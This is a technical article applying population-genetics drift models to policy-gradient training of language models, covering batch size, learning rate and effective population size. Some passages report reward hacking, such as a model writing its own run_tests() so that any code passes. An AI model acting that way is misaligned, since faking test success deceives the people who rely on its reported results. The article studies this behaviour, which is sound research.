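# Batch size and learning rate as genetic drift versus selection in policy-gradient training

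## Policy-gradient training and genetic drift: the background

Policy-gradient training is a kind of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model improves by trial and error. The model produces a batch of answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and an update shifts the model toward the answers that scored well. Developers use this method to make large language models better at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the result. Each update is based on a limited sample of answers, so part of every change to the model is due to chance.

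Population geneticists study a process of this form, the change in the frequencies of gene variants over generations, and have had mathematics for it for about a century. Variants that help their carriers reproduce tend to spread, which is natural selection. Frequencies also change at random, because a finite number of parents leave a finite number of offspring. In a small population this random change, called genetic drift, can override selection, so that a useful variant dies out by chance. The comparison with training matters most for behaviours that earn reward without doing the task, because some of them are very rare when training starts and chance affects rare types the most.

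### One training step

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers call this set of probabilities the policy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one training step into four operations:

1. The current model writes a number of complete answers, called rollouts. The batch size B is the number of rollouts that one update averages over. It equals the number of prompts in the step times the number of rollouts per prompt.
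2. A programmed rule or a learned reward model gives each rollout a reward r.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward, for instance the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. What remains is the rollout's advantage A, which is positive for better-than-average answers and negative for the rest.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters θ so that rollouts with positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with negative advantage less probable.

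For a whole batch, the fourth operation in its simplest form is

Δθ = η · (1/B) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability of answer yᵢ given prompt xᵢ, and the gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. The learning rate η is a setting that scales the whole step.

Suppose that every reward is positive. Without a baseline, the update would push up the probability of every answer in the batch, including bad ones. Over many batches these pushes would balance out, since probabilities must sum to one, but any single batch would favour the answers that happened to be in it. Subtracting a constant baseline from the rewards removes much of this noise and leaves the average update unchanged.

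Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older standard, trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second model. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

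If one answer in a group of 16 earns 1 and the other fifteen earn 0, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the successful answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight of the 16 succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The full GRPO algorithm also limits how far one update can go and often penalises departure from a reference model. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes GRPO as the main algorithm for training models on verifiable reasoning tasks, and shows that without these two additions it reduces to a policy gradient with normalised advantages.

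In practice, batches hold hundreds of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate η of 10⁻⁶. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained its reasoning model with 32 questions and 16 rollouts each, so B = 512, and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Other researchers use learning rates more than ten times higher when they train only small add-on matrices and leave the model's own weights fixed. Because η alone doesn't determine how far a behaviour moves, we also need the effective step h, which is the distance one update moves a behaviour's probability p, or its log-odds log(p/(1−p)), per unit of advantage. It rises with η but also depends on the model and the optimizer.

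"Behaviour" here means a class of answers, such as all programs that solve a problem in the same way, even if they differ in every line. p is the total probability of the answers in the class.

### Reward hacking

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward signal to earn high reward without accomplishing the intended task. A behaviour that does this is an exploit, while an honest solution earns its reward by doing the task.

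*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple case. A model must solve programming problems, and the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but does not show the function. The model can write its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one and can approve any code. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did this or attempted it in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to evaluation problems were reward hacks, and another 14% were correct but still included a substitute test function.

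Deng and colleagues trained models in the same kind of environment and published the reward rule. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and code that passes either the genuine tests or the model's own tests earns 3 more. An exploit and an honest solution therefore both earn 3.5. GRPO's normalisation removes the scale of the rewards, so a lone exploit among fifteen programs that compile but fail gets an advantage of 3.87, as would a lone honest solution. The reward favours an exploit over failure but not over an honest solution.

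Their count of hacks is somewhat wider than the definition above, because it includes answers that solve the problem correctly but tamper with the tests. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks, and found that onset varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

Reward hacking also occurs in environments without a deliberate loophole. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because they had led to reward hacking in large-scale training. When it did use a preference-based reward, it did so only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, for a similar reason.

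### The Wright–Fisher model

The standard model of genetic drift bears the names of Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, whose 1922 paper brought random frequency changes in finite populations into the mathematics of evolution. Czuppon and Traulsen (2021), in *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit*, present it as follows. A population always has N individuals, each of type A or type B. In every generation, each new individual picks a parent at random from the previous generation and inherits its type. If A has a fitness advantage s and k individuals are of type A, the probability of picking an A parent is

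(1+s)k / ((1+s)k + N − k)

The whole population then turns over at once. Write p = k/N for the frequency of A. For small s, the average change in one generation is

s · p(1−p)

and the variance of that change, which comes from the random choice of parents, is

p(1−p)/N

The first expression is selection and the second is genetic drift, and population size appears only in the second. Selection is even simpler on the log-odds scale. Whatever p is, selection makes the log-odds of the expected frequency in the next generation higher than the current log-odds by log(1+s), or roughly s, so the selection coefficient s works as a growth rate.

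Many textbooks have 2N where these formulas have N. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, for instance, gives the variance as p(1−p) divided by twice the number of adults, because humans and most animals carry two copies of each gene. A rollout is a single draw, so N is correct here.

The first example is a neutral type, with s = 0, that makes up 10 of 100 individuals. Its expected number in the next generation is still 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so 7 or 13 would be common. If the number is 13, the expected number for the generation after that is also 13. The frequency has no tendency to return to its starting value, so the deviations accumulate. *Allele frequency divergence reveals ubiquitous influence of positive selection in Drosophila* gives the variance after t generations as p(1−p)[1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵗ], written here with N in place of 2N. The standard deviation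 of the frequency is therefore 0.03 after one generation and 0.19 after fifty, while the mean stays at 0.10.

The frequency stops wandering only when one type has disappeared, which *An introduction to the mathematical structure of the Wright–Fisher model* notes happens eventually with probability one. Geneticists call a type lost when its frequency reaches zero and fixed when it reaches one. A neutral type's mean frequency stays at its starting value, p, and its final frequency is either 0 or 1, so it becomes fixed with probability p. If a thousand populations start with 10% of type A, about a hundred end up entirely A and the rest lose it.

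If the type has a 5% advantage, then at p = 0.1 and N = 100, selection adds 0.0045 to its frequency in a generation, while the standard deviation of the sampling noise is 0.03, nearly seven times as much. Over many generations, the effect of selection grows faster than the noise because its contributions add up in one direction while random ones partly cancel. If p stayed near 0.1, the accumulated effect of selection would match the accumulated noise after about 44 generations. A very rare type may disappear before then. One copy among 100 leaves no offspring in the next generation with probability 0.37 if it is neutral, and with probability 0.35 if it has the 5% advantage.

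In real populations, some individuals leave dozens of offspring and many leave none, so the variance of the frequency change exceeds p(1−p)/N. Geneticists account for this with the effective population size N_e, the size of an ideal Wright–Fisher population that would show the same amount of genetic drift. One common version, used in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, divides N by the ratio of the variance to the mean of the number of offspring. If the variance is five times the mean, a population of 1,000 has an N_e of 200. More generally, one can measure the variance of the frequency change in a single generation and solve for the N that would produce it. The same method works for a training run, where N_e depends on the size of the step as well as the number of rollouts.

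### The two processes side by side

*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that drawing a random individual from a population is the same operation as sampling an action from a policy, since both are draws from a list of proportions that sum to one. The average dynamics can also match. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) considers natural-gradient ascent, a version of the policy gradient that measures step length by the change in probabilities instead of parameters. The probability p of each behaviour then grows at the rate p × (its reward − the average reward), which is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. With only two behaviours, this rate equals p(1−p) times the difference between their rewards, which is the selection term of the Wright–Fisher model with the reward gap in place of s.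 Ordinary gradient ascent gives a distorted version of the same equation, in which rare behaviours grow more slowly.

| Policy-gradient training | Population genetics |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Type |
| Probability of the behaviour, p | Frequency of the type, p |
| Batch of B rollouts | Generation of N individuals |
| Reward gap, scaled by the effective step | Fitness gap, s |
| Sampling noise in the update | Genetic drift |

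The word "drift" has two conflicting meanings in this literature. In genetics it means the random part of a change, but in stochastic calculus, the mathematics of randomly moving quantities, it means the average part, which geneticists would attribute to selection. Rad and colleagues use both senses. They call the systematic decline in the probability of wrong answers "drift", and they use "pure drift" for the case where the reward carries no information and there is no systematic change. Czuppon and Traulsen avoid the conflict by calling the average part the infinitesimal mean. For training, the average part can be called the "mean update" and the random part "genetic drift".

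The correspondence in the third row of the table is inexact. A new generation replaces the old one, so a type that leaves no offspring is gone. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes a case in machine learning where this holds exactly. A simple word-frequency model is fitted to a body of text, the model's output replaces the text, and the process repeats. A rare word that the model happens not to produce in one round never returns. In policy-gradient training, the algorithm uses each batch to adjust the policy slightly, then discards the batch. At the initial rate of 0.09% in *Steering RL Training*, a batch of 256 rollouts contains 0.23 exploits on average, and about four batches in five contain none (more, if the exploits cluster on a few prompts). In a Wright–Fisher population, the first such generation would have eliminated the exploit, but in the training runs it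 survived these gaps and took over. Still, an exploit gains nothing from a batch that doesn't contain it, and the update may raise the probability of its competitors. This leaves open whether noise can remove a behaviour that reward favours.

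## How sampling noise in the update becomes genetic drift

Whether chance can remove a behaviour that reward favours depends on how large the noise is relative to the mean update. To compare the two, we need the training run's effective population size, which we can derive in a few lines of algebra for two behaviours and a natural-gradient update.

### The mean and variance of one update

Suppose that each rollout is an exploit with probability p and something else with probability 1 − p. Let xᵢ be 1 if rollout i is an exploit and 0 if it is not. A single parameter, the log-odds θ = log(p/(1−p)), then describes the whole policy. The derivative of a rollout's log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for an exploit and −p for any other rollout, which is xᵢ − p in both cases. The policy gradient is therefore

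(1/B) · Σ Aᵢ(xᵢ − p)

A natural-gradient update divides this by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the probabilities respond to the parameter, which equals p(1−p) here. It then moves θ by h times the result. Since a small change in θ changes p by p(1−p) times as much, the two factors cancel. If p′ is the probability after the update,

p′ − p = h · (1/B) · Σ Aᵢ(xᵢ − p)

A rollout is an exploit with probability p, in which case it contributes 1 − p times its advantage to the sum. Otherwise, it contributes −p times its advantage. The average contribution per rollout is therefore p(1−p)Δ, where Δ is the average advantage of exploits minus that of other rollouts. A baseline shared by all rollouts cancels out of this difference, so Δ is the gap in average reward unless the algorithm also rescales the rewards.

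The variance depends on the squared contributions. Exploits add p(1−p)² times their mean squared advantage, and other rollouts add (1−p)p² times theirs. Both terms contain p(1−p), so we can write their sum as v · p(1−p), where v is a mean squared advantage that gives exploits the weight 1 − p and other rollouts the weight p. The exact variance is smaller by the square of the average contribution, which is negligible if the exploit is rare or the gap is small. Averaging over B independent rollouts divides the variance by B. One update thus has

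mean change = hΔ · p(1−p)

variance = h²v · p(1−p)/B

Because of the weights, v for a rare exploit is nearly the mean squared advantage of the exploits alone, which can be far above the batch average. In GRPO, for example, a lone exploit among fifteen failures has an advantage of 3.87, so v is about 15, while normalisation keeps the batch's mean squared advantage at or below 1.

### The effective population size

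The corresponding expressions in the Wright–Fisher model are s · p(1−p) and p(1−p)/N. Setting each pair equal gives

s = hΔ

N_e = B/(h²v)

N_e s = BΔ/(hv)

The match is exact when h is 1 and every rollout has an advantage of 1, as it would if every reward were 1 and the algorithm subtracted no baseline. The update then reduces to p′ = (1/B) Σ xᵢ, so the new probability is the share of exploits in the batch. This is Wright–Fisher sampling with N_e = B. With a smaller h, the policy moves only part of the way towards that share, so it fluctuates like a larger population.

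For B = 128 and v = 1, N_e is 128 if h = 1 and 12,800 if h = 0.1. Both cases use the same number of rollouts, so batch size alone is a poor guide to the amount of genetic drift. For the lone exploit with v ≈ 15, N_e drops to about 9 if h = 1 and 850 if h = 0.1.

The derivation treats rollouts as independent, but rollouts for the same prompt are correlated. For example, an exploit might make up 0.1% of all rollouts but work on only 1% of prompts, where its probability is 10%. With groups of 16, the variance of the number of exploits in a batch is then about 2.5 times what it would be if every prompt had the same 0.1% probability. If the exploits' advantages stayed the same, N_e would fall by that factor. In GRPO, several exploits in one group lower each other's advantage, so 2.5 is a rough figure.

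### Noise per step and noise per unit of learning

Reducing h from 1 to 0.1 makes N_e a hundred times larger but also makes selection ten times weaker. The table shows the effect on a behaviour with a reward gap of Δ = 0.1 and v = 1. A "unit of learning" is an increase of 1 in the behaviour's average log-odds, which takes 1/(hΔ) steps.

| B | h | N_e | s | Steps per unit of learning | Rollouts per unit of learning | N_e s |
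|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 128 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,280 | 12.8 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 12,800 | 0.01 | 100 | 12,800 | 128 |
| 1,280 | 1 | 1,280 | 0.1 | 10 | 12,800 | 128 |

Each step adds variance proportional to h²/B, and a unit of learning takes a number of steps proportional to 1/h, so the variance accumulated over a unit of learning is proportional to h/B. For a behaviour with p near 0.1, the mean update would add roughly 0.09 to its probability over one unit of learning if p(1−p) stayed constant. The standard deviation of the accumulated noise would be 0.084 in the first row of the table (h = 1, B = 128), which is about as large as the mean change, and 0.027 in the other two rows.

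To see why h/B matters more for the outcome, measure time τ in units of learning instead of steps. For small steps, the process is then approximately

dp = p(1−p) dτ + √(p(1−p)/(N_e s)) dW

where dW is a random increment with mean zero and variance dτ. The settings h, B, Δ and v now appear only through N_e s. Two runs with the same starting probability and the same N_e s have the same chance of losing the behaviour and the same chance of fixing it, although one may take ten times as many steps. The last two rows of the table are such a pair. Population geneticists get the same result from the original model. In *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, the selection term for weak selection is N times the fitness difference times x(1−x), where x is the type's frequency, while the noise term is √(x(1−x)). Population size and fitness difference enter only as a product.

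N_e s also equals the number of rollouts per unit of learning multiplied by Δ²/v, which measures how much information a single rollout carries about the reward gap. Lowering h and raising B both reduce the role of chance for the same reason: the model trains on more rollouts before its behaviour changes much.

Noise per step still matters when Δ is zero, because time can't be measured in units of learning and the number of steps relative to N_e determines how far the probabilities drift. The length of the run also matters, because a run that ends after a fraction of a unit of learning is too short for selection to cause fixation or loss.

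The equation for dp also assumes that a single rollout changes p by a small fraction of its value, which requires h|A|/B to be much smaller than p. A rare exploit can easily violate this. At a probability of 0.09%, most batches of 128 rollouts contain no exploit. If the advantages sum to zero, as they do with a group-average baseline, such a batch leaves p unchanged in the two-behaviour model. With h = 0.1, a single exploit with an advantage of 3.87 adds 0.003 to p, more than quadrupling it. The formula for N_e gives the variance of these jumps correctly to first order, but a smooth random path describes them poorly until the exploit becomes more common.

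### Two published diffusion equations

At least two papers from January 2026 model policy-gradient training as a Wright–Fisher process. Both get the general form right but need a correction before one can use them to compare noise with selection.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, want to explain why training reduces the variety of a model's solutions. Their appendix H models an update as follows. A batch of B solutions is a random draw from the current policy p. Let N be the list of how often each solution occurs, so that N/B − p is the sampling error in the proportions. The policy then changes by

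η · (F(p) + N/B − p)

where F(p) is the mean update, including a small term that favours spread-out probabilities. Here η multiplies a change in the probabilities themselves, so it corresponds to h. Theorem H.1 concerns what happens as η approaches zero, with time measured in units of 1/η steps. If η/B vanishes, the process follows an ordinary differential equation with no noise. If η/B approaches a positive constant γ, it follows a Wright–Fisher diffusion in which each probability gains variance at the rate γ · p(1−p). The paper supports the theorem with a sketch of a proof.

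The correct ratio for this update is η/B. In the terms used above, it is h/B with v = 1, the noise per unit of learning when the reward gap is of order one. The theorem in the paper's appendix gives the size of the noise as √(η/B), which is consistent with the appendix's update rule. The main text incorrectly gives it as 1/√B, which would make the noise independent of the learning rate and, at η = 0.1, make its variance ten times too large.

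However, the second limit in the theorem cannot occur as stated. B is a whole number, so η/B is never larger than η. If η approaches zero, so does η/B, which leaves only the noise-free equation. The diffusion can still serve as an approximation, since a real run has a small but positive η/B and a correspondingly small amount of noise. A diffusion does appear in the limit if the reward gap shrinks in proportion to the step and the process is followed for a number of steps proportional to N_e. N_e then grows without bound while N_e s stays fixed. Population genetics uses the same kind of limit. *The frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (2011) derives a diffusion for the case where selection and genetic drift balance, and shows that the noise-free replicator equation can approximate the early dynamics well but does not govern the long-run average.

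A more serious problem is that the update does not multiply the sampling error N/B − p by an advantage. When all 128 rollouts in a batch earn the same reward, every GRPO advantage is zero and the reward leaves the model unchanged. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, a behaviour with probability one half would still move by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.044η. Their noise term matches the special case above, in which every rollout has an advantage of 1. Multiplying each rollout's contribution by its advantage corrects the equation and introduces the factor v, which is zero when all rewards are equal. This correction matters most for behaviours that earn the same reward as each other.

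The model also keeps every probability above a small floor, so no solution can disappear completely. Mutation has a similar effect in genetics. In the version of the Wright–Fisher diffusion that *Poisson Random Fields for Dynamic Feature Models* (2016) uses, mutation pushes a type's frequency back whenever it nears zero or one, so neither type is permanently lost.

Rad and colleagues treat the recurring ways of solving one prompt as the competing types. For a group of G rollouts, section 5.3 of their paper gives

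dp = (mean update) dt + (η√ν/√G) · Σ(p)^½ dW

where ν is a constant they call the diffusion speed. Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of a single draw from the policy, and the variance of any one behaviour in it is p(1−p). They credit this form of the noise to earlier work by Dang and colleagues. On its own, the noise term is that of a natural-gradient update with h = η, B = G and v = ν.

The paper's mean update is of a different type because it comes from a plain softmax update, which adjusts a separate logit (an unnormalised log-probability) for each behaviour. In the derivation in appendix C, the policy gradient first changes the logits by ηΣ(p)A on average, where A is now the list of the behaviours' average advantages. Multiplying a small change in the logits by Σ(p) gives the resulting change in the probabilities. The mean update in the probabilities is therefore ηΣ(p)²A, and a rare behaviour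 grows in proportion to p².

The noise should go through the same two stages. Averaging G rollouts gives the logits a random change with covariance proportional to Σ(p)/G. Converting this change to a change in probabilities multiplies it by Σ(p), which multiplies the covariance by Σ(p) twice. The covariance of the probabilities is then proportional to Σ(p)³/G, so the matrix in front of dW should be Σ(p)^(3/2). Section 5.3 instead applies the covariance of the draws directly to the probabilities, so its equation combines a plain-softmax mean update with natural-gradient noise.

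For two behaviours with a single logit between them, the three versions are as follows.

| Version | Mean change | Variance | Mean divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | hΔ · p(1−p) | h²v · p(1−p)/B | BΔ/(hv) |
| Plain softmax | ηΔ · [p(1−p)]² | η²v · [p(1−p)]³/B | BΔ/(ηv · p(1−p)) |
| Rad and colleagues, section 5.3 | ηΔ · [p(1−p)]² | η²ν · p(1−p)/G | GΔ · p(1−p)/(ην) |

The last column gives N_e s, or its local value where it depends on p. In the consistent plain-softmax version, N_e s rises as a behaviour becomes rarer, because the effective step, h = η · p(1−p), shrinks. A rare exploit then grows very slowly but steadily, because the noise shrinks even faster than the growth. In the mixed version, N_e s falls towards zero as the behaviour becomes rarer, so noise would outweigh selection and a rare exploit's frequency would change by pure chance. With equal batches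 and v = ν, the two values of N_e s differ by a factor of about a million at p = 0.001.

Using Σ(p)^(3/2) for the noise would repair the equation, as would keeping the noise and changing the mean update to ηΣ(p)A. The paper derives that mean update for a version of GRPO that penalises departure from the current policy. Its central result is that training can improve accuracy only if the reward checker is better than chance. This result concerns the direction of the mean update and doesn't depend on the noise.

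Rad and colleagues add that normalising the advantages changes the size of the noise by a factor of order one. This is reasonable for common behaviours, but the squared advantage of a single success in a group of G rollouts is G − 1, or 63 with the 64 rollouts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used.

### The same ratio in supervised learning

Researchers used the ratio of learning rate to batch size in supervised learning well before anyone applied it to language-model reinforcement learning. Stochastic gradient descent moves a model's parameters by η times the average gradient of B training examples, so by the same argument as for h/B, the noise per unit of distance along the mean gradient is proportional to η/B. Mandt and colleagues in 2017 and Smith and Le in 2018 described training in terms of this ratio.

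A practical consequence is the linear scaling rule, which *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes to Goyal and colleagues (2017). If the batch size doubles, so should the learning rate, which keeps η/B constant. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the rule holds approximately when batches are small relative to the noise in the gradient, and that Krizhevsky had earlier proposed scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The square root is also the usual rule for Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, because Adam's rescaling makes h depend on B.

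In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues defined the gradient noise scale, whose formula doesn't include the learning rate. In its simple form, it is the variance of one example's gradient, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. This gives the batch size at which the noise in a single update is as large as the signal. Increasing the batch size makes each step considerably more accurate when the batch is well below this scale, but brings little benefit when it is well above. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) cautions that the derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, which is not the case when training with Adam.

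For the two-behaviour model, the gradient noise scale is

v/(p(1−p)Δ²)

If all exploits have the same advantage and are rare, v is close to Δ² and the noise scale is close to 1/p. At the starting rate of 0.09% in *Steering RL Training*, the noise scale would be about 1,100 rollouts. Dividing the noise scale by the batch size gives the number of steps after which the accumulated mean update would be as large as the accumulated noise, if p stayed roughly constant. For the Wright–Fisher population of 100 with a 5% advantage and p = 0.1, the noise scale is about 4,400 individuals, which gives the 44 generations mentioned earlier.

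### Measurements in reinforcement learning

Researchers can estimate the gradient noise scale by comparing gradients at different batch sizes, because the expected squared length of a batch gradient is the squared length of the true gradient plus a noise term proportional to 1/B. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) did this with batches of 64 and 1,024, but the result was largely unrelated to the best batch size in its setting, where a model learns to predict future reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measured noise scales for policy gradients on simulated control tasks and found higher values for longer tasks.

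Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO. They varied the batch from 512 to 32,768 rollouts and measured the gradient's length. If noise dominates, this length should fall as the inverse square root of the batch size, a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. Between 512 and 8,192 rollouts, the slope was −0.468. The last doubling, from 16,384 to 32,768, reduced the length to 0.823 times its previous value, whereas pure noise would have reduced it to 0.707.

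The reduction to 0.823 implies a noise scale of roughly 30,000 rollouts, which would also produce a slope of −0.46 over the smaller batches, close to the observed one. Typical batches of 512 or 1,024 rollouts would then be 30 to 60 times too small for the signal to equal the noise in one step. The estimate is crude because the runs had different learning rates and the policies in the largest-batch runs learned at a different pace. The same method also gives inconsistent results for the PPO runs in the same paper. The flattening between 2,048 and 4,096 rollouts would imply a noise scale of only about 1,200, but the slope of −0.471 at smaller batches suggests a much higher value.

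In the same experiments, Li, Wang and colleagues compared 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each to 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, then repeated the comparison with twice as many prompts. Runs with the same total number of rollouts had similar learning curves and gradient lengths. The total number of rollouts is therefore a better measure of batch size than the number of prompts, at least for groups of 8 and 16, which supports using it as B in N_e.

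In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the number of rollouts in each update was 60 to 2,000 times smaller than the measured noise scale, so almost all of an individual update was noise. They then tested whether noise also caused training to collapse. If a run collapses once the accumulated mean update reaches some threshold, doubling the learning rate at a fixed batch size should halve the number of rollouts before collapse. If it collapses once the accumulated noise reaches a threshold, doubling the learning rate should cut that number to a quarter. In 21 runs without clipping (the limit on how far one update can go), 18 of which collapsed, doubling the learning rate reduced the number by a factor of about 1.6. This is a somewhat smaller reduction than either explanation predicts, but the fits clearly rule out the noise explanation,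 and a law based on the mean update fits acceptably.

They attribute this to noise spreading over very many directions in parameter space, while the mean update keeps adding up along one. Collapse of this kind involves the whole model, so we can't infer from it how chance affects one rare exploit. That depends on the part of the noise that changes the exploit's own probability, and we can't determine its size from a noise scale for the entire gradient.

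## What happens when two behaviours earn the same reward

Two behaviours can earn the same reward, such as two correct proofs, or an exploit and an honest solution that both pass the tests. The reward gap Δ is then zero, so in the natural-gradient model only genetic drift changes their relative proportions. This makes equal rewards the easiest case for studying noise on its own. How far the proportions drift depends on the effective population size and on whether other answers fail.

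### Neutral bits in estimation-of-distribution algorithms

The sharpest mathematical results come from a family of optimisation methods that work much like policy gradients. Krejca and Witt (2018), in *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, describe algorithms that draw candidate solutions from a probability distribution, score them, and use the scores to adjust the distribution. In the simplest versions, each candidate is a string of bits, and the algorithm stores the probability p of a 1 at each position. After each round it discards the candidates and keeps only the probabilities. Three of these algorithms differ in how they update p:

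- The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) selects the μ best candidates and sets p to the share of 1s among them.
- Population-based incremental learning (PBIL) moves p only a fraction ρ of the way towards that share, so that p′ = (1−ρ)p + ρ · share.
- The compact genetic algorithm draws two candidates. Where their bits differ, it moves p by 1/K towards the bit of the better candidate.

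Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, analyse a neutral bit, which has no effect on the score. Its probability starts at one half and has no tendency to rise or fall. For such a bit, the μ selected candidates are simply μ random draws, so UMDA is exactly Wright–Fisher sampling with a population of μ. PBIL is the natural-gradient update with B = μ, h = ρ and an advantage of 1 for every selected candidate. The formula N_e = B/(h²v) therefore gives μ/ρ². Doerr and Zheng's variances lead to the same value:

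| Algorithm | Variance of one update | N_e | Order of the time to reach a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMDA | p(1−p)/μ | μ | μ |
| PBIL | ρ²p(1−p)/μ | μ/ρ² | μ/ρ² |
| Compact genetic algorithm | 2p(1−p)/K² | K²/2 | K² |

The last column contains their main theorems. "Of order μ" means that the expected number of rounds lies between two constant multiples of μ. In all three cases, the time is proportional to N_e.

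Under the diffusion approximation, a neutral type that starts at one half leaves the range from 1/4 to 3/4 after about 0.26 N_e steps on average, and reaches 0 or 1 after about 1.39 N_e. With B = 128, v = 1 and h = 0.1, N_e is 12,800, so these times are about 3,300 and 17,700 steps. With h = 1, they are 33 and 177 steps.

PBIL never reaches a boundary, because a round without 1s only multiplies p by 1−ρ. Doerr and Zheng show that the bit is still lost in practice. If no more 1s appear, p shrinks geometrically, and the expected number of 1s in all future rounds is at most about μp/ρ. Once p is below roughly ρ/(2μ), the algorithm has a substantial probability of never drawing another 1. If it does draw one, p may recover for a while, but the expected number of such recoveries is bounded by a constant.

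The proofs also give a limit on the learning rate. For PBIL, the probability that a neutral bit stays within a distance γ of one half for T rounds is at least

1 − 2 exp(−γ²μ/(2ρ²T))

Suppose that we want D neutral bits to all stay between 1/4 and 3/4 for T rounds with 90% probability. Applying the bound to each bit and adding the failure probabilities gives

ρ ≤ (1/4) · √(μ/(2T ln(20D)))

For μ = 128 and T = 1,000, the learning-rate limit is 0.037 for a single bit and 0.020 for a thousand bits. The number of neutral bits matters little, but a run four times as long needs half the learning rate. The limit is conservative because it guarantees the outcome rather than just making it likely on average. Doerr and Zheng prove that a bit that favours 1 is also protected, since its probability of being 1 takes at least this long, in order of magnitude, to fall to 1/4.

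Genetic drift can cause harm even when a bit is only temporarily neutral. On some test problems, a later bit has no effect on the score until the earlier bits are correct, and by then its probability may already be close to the wrong boundary. Doerr and Zheng suggest that this explains an earlier result by Lehre and Nguyen, who proved that UMDA needs time exponential in μ on one such problem when μ is small compared with the number of bits.

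### Why the noise depends on failures

PBIL gives every selected candidate the same positive weight. In GRPO, a group of 16 rollouts that all succeed has no effect, even if nine used one correct method and seven used another.

The noise returns once some rollouts fail. Suppose a group contains five answers of type a, three of type b and eight failures, with a reward of 1 for success. The average reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of 0.5 before normalisation. A natural-gradient update then adds 0.156h to the probability of a and 0.094h to that of b. Both types should gain probability from the failures, but type a gains more than type b only because it happened to appear more often.

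To get the effective population size for this contest, let S be the total probability of success and q the share of it that belongs to a. Given the number of successes in a batch, the number of type a is binomial, so q has no average tendency to change. If every success has advantage A, the variance of the change in q is approximately

h²A² · q(1−q)/(BS)

and therefore

N_e = BS/(h²A²)

Without a baseline, A is 1. Subtracting the average makes it 1 − S, and also dividing by the standard deviation makes it √((1−S)/S). For B = 128, h = 0.1 and large groups, N_e takes these values:

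| Success rate S | No baseline | Average subtracted | Average subtracted and normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,280 | 1,580 | 142 |
| 50% | 6,400 | 25,600 | 6,400 |
| 90% | 11,520 | 1,152,000 | 103,680 |
| 100% | 12,800 | no genetic drift | no genetic drift |

The relative frequencies of equally rewarded answers drift at random mainly early in training, while the model still fails often. Normalisation makes this period much noisier because it gives rare successes large advantages.

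Training that removes the failures also limits total genetic drift. Suppose two equally good answers start at 5% each and the success rate rises from 10% to 100% along its average path. Adding up the variance over the whole run gives a standard deviation around the expected 50:50 split of 3.6 percentage points if the algorithm only subtracts the average reward, and 5.9 points if it also normalises. Neither answer comes close to fixation. Without this baseline, the noise would continue after the last failure and one answer would eventually take over.

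### Equally good answers in language-model training

Several papers nevertheless argue that policy-gradient training reduces a set of equally good answers to one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) considers a policy that chooses between K good options, which earn 1, and one bad option, which earns 0, with a separate logit for each. Theorem C.1 in the paper states that, with a small learning rate and no penalty for departing from the initial policy, the probability of one good option is certain to approach 1. The theorem covers GRPO and also REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, here without a baseline and with one sample per step.

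The proof has two parts. First, the bad option's probability goes to zero because its logit can only fall. Second, the good options' probabilities move apart. On average, the update raises a likelier good option's logit at least as much as a less likely one's, and random fluctuations keep pushing the two apart. Dang and colleagues conclude that the odds against the leading option shrink on average at every step and must therefore go to zero.

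This last step has a gap. Let u be the amount by which the leader's logit gains on a competitor's in one update. The proof requires the average of exp(−u) to be below 1, but shows only that the average of exp(u) is above 1. That isn't enough, because both averages exceed 1 if u is noise with mean zero. In REINFORCE, u is close to such noise once the bad option is very rare.

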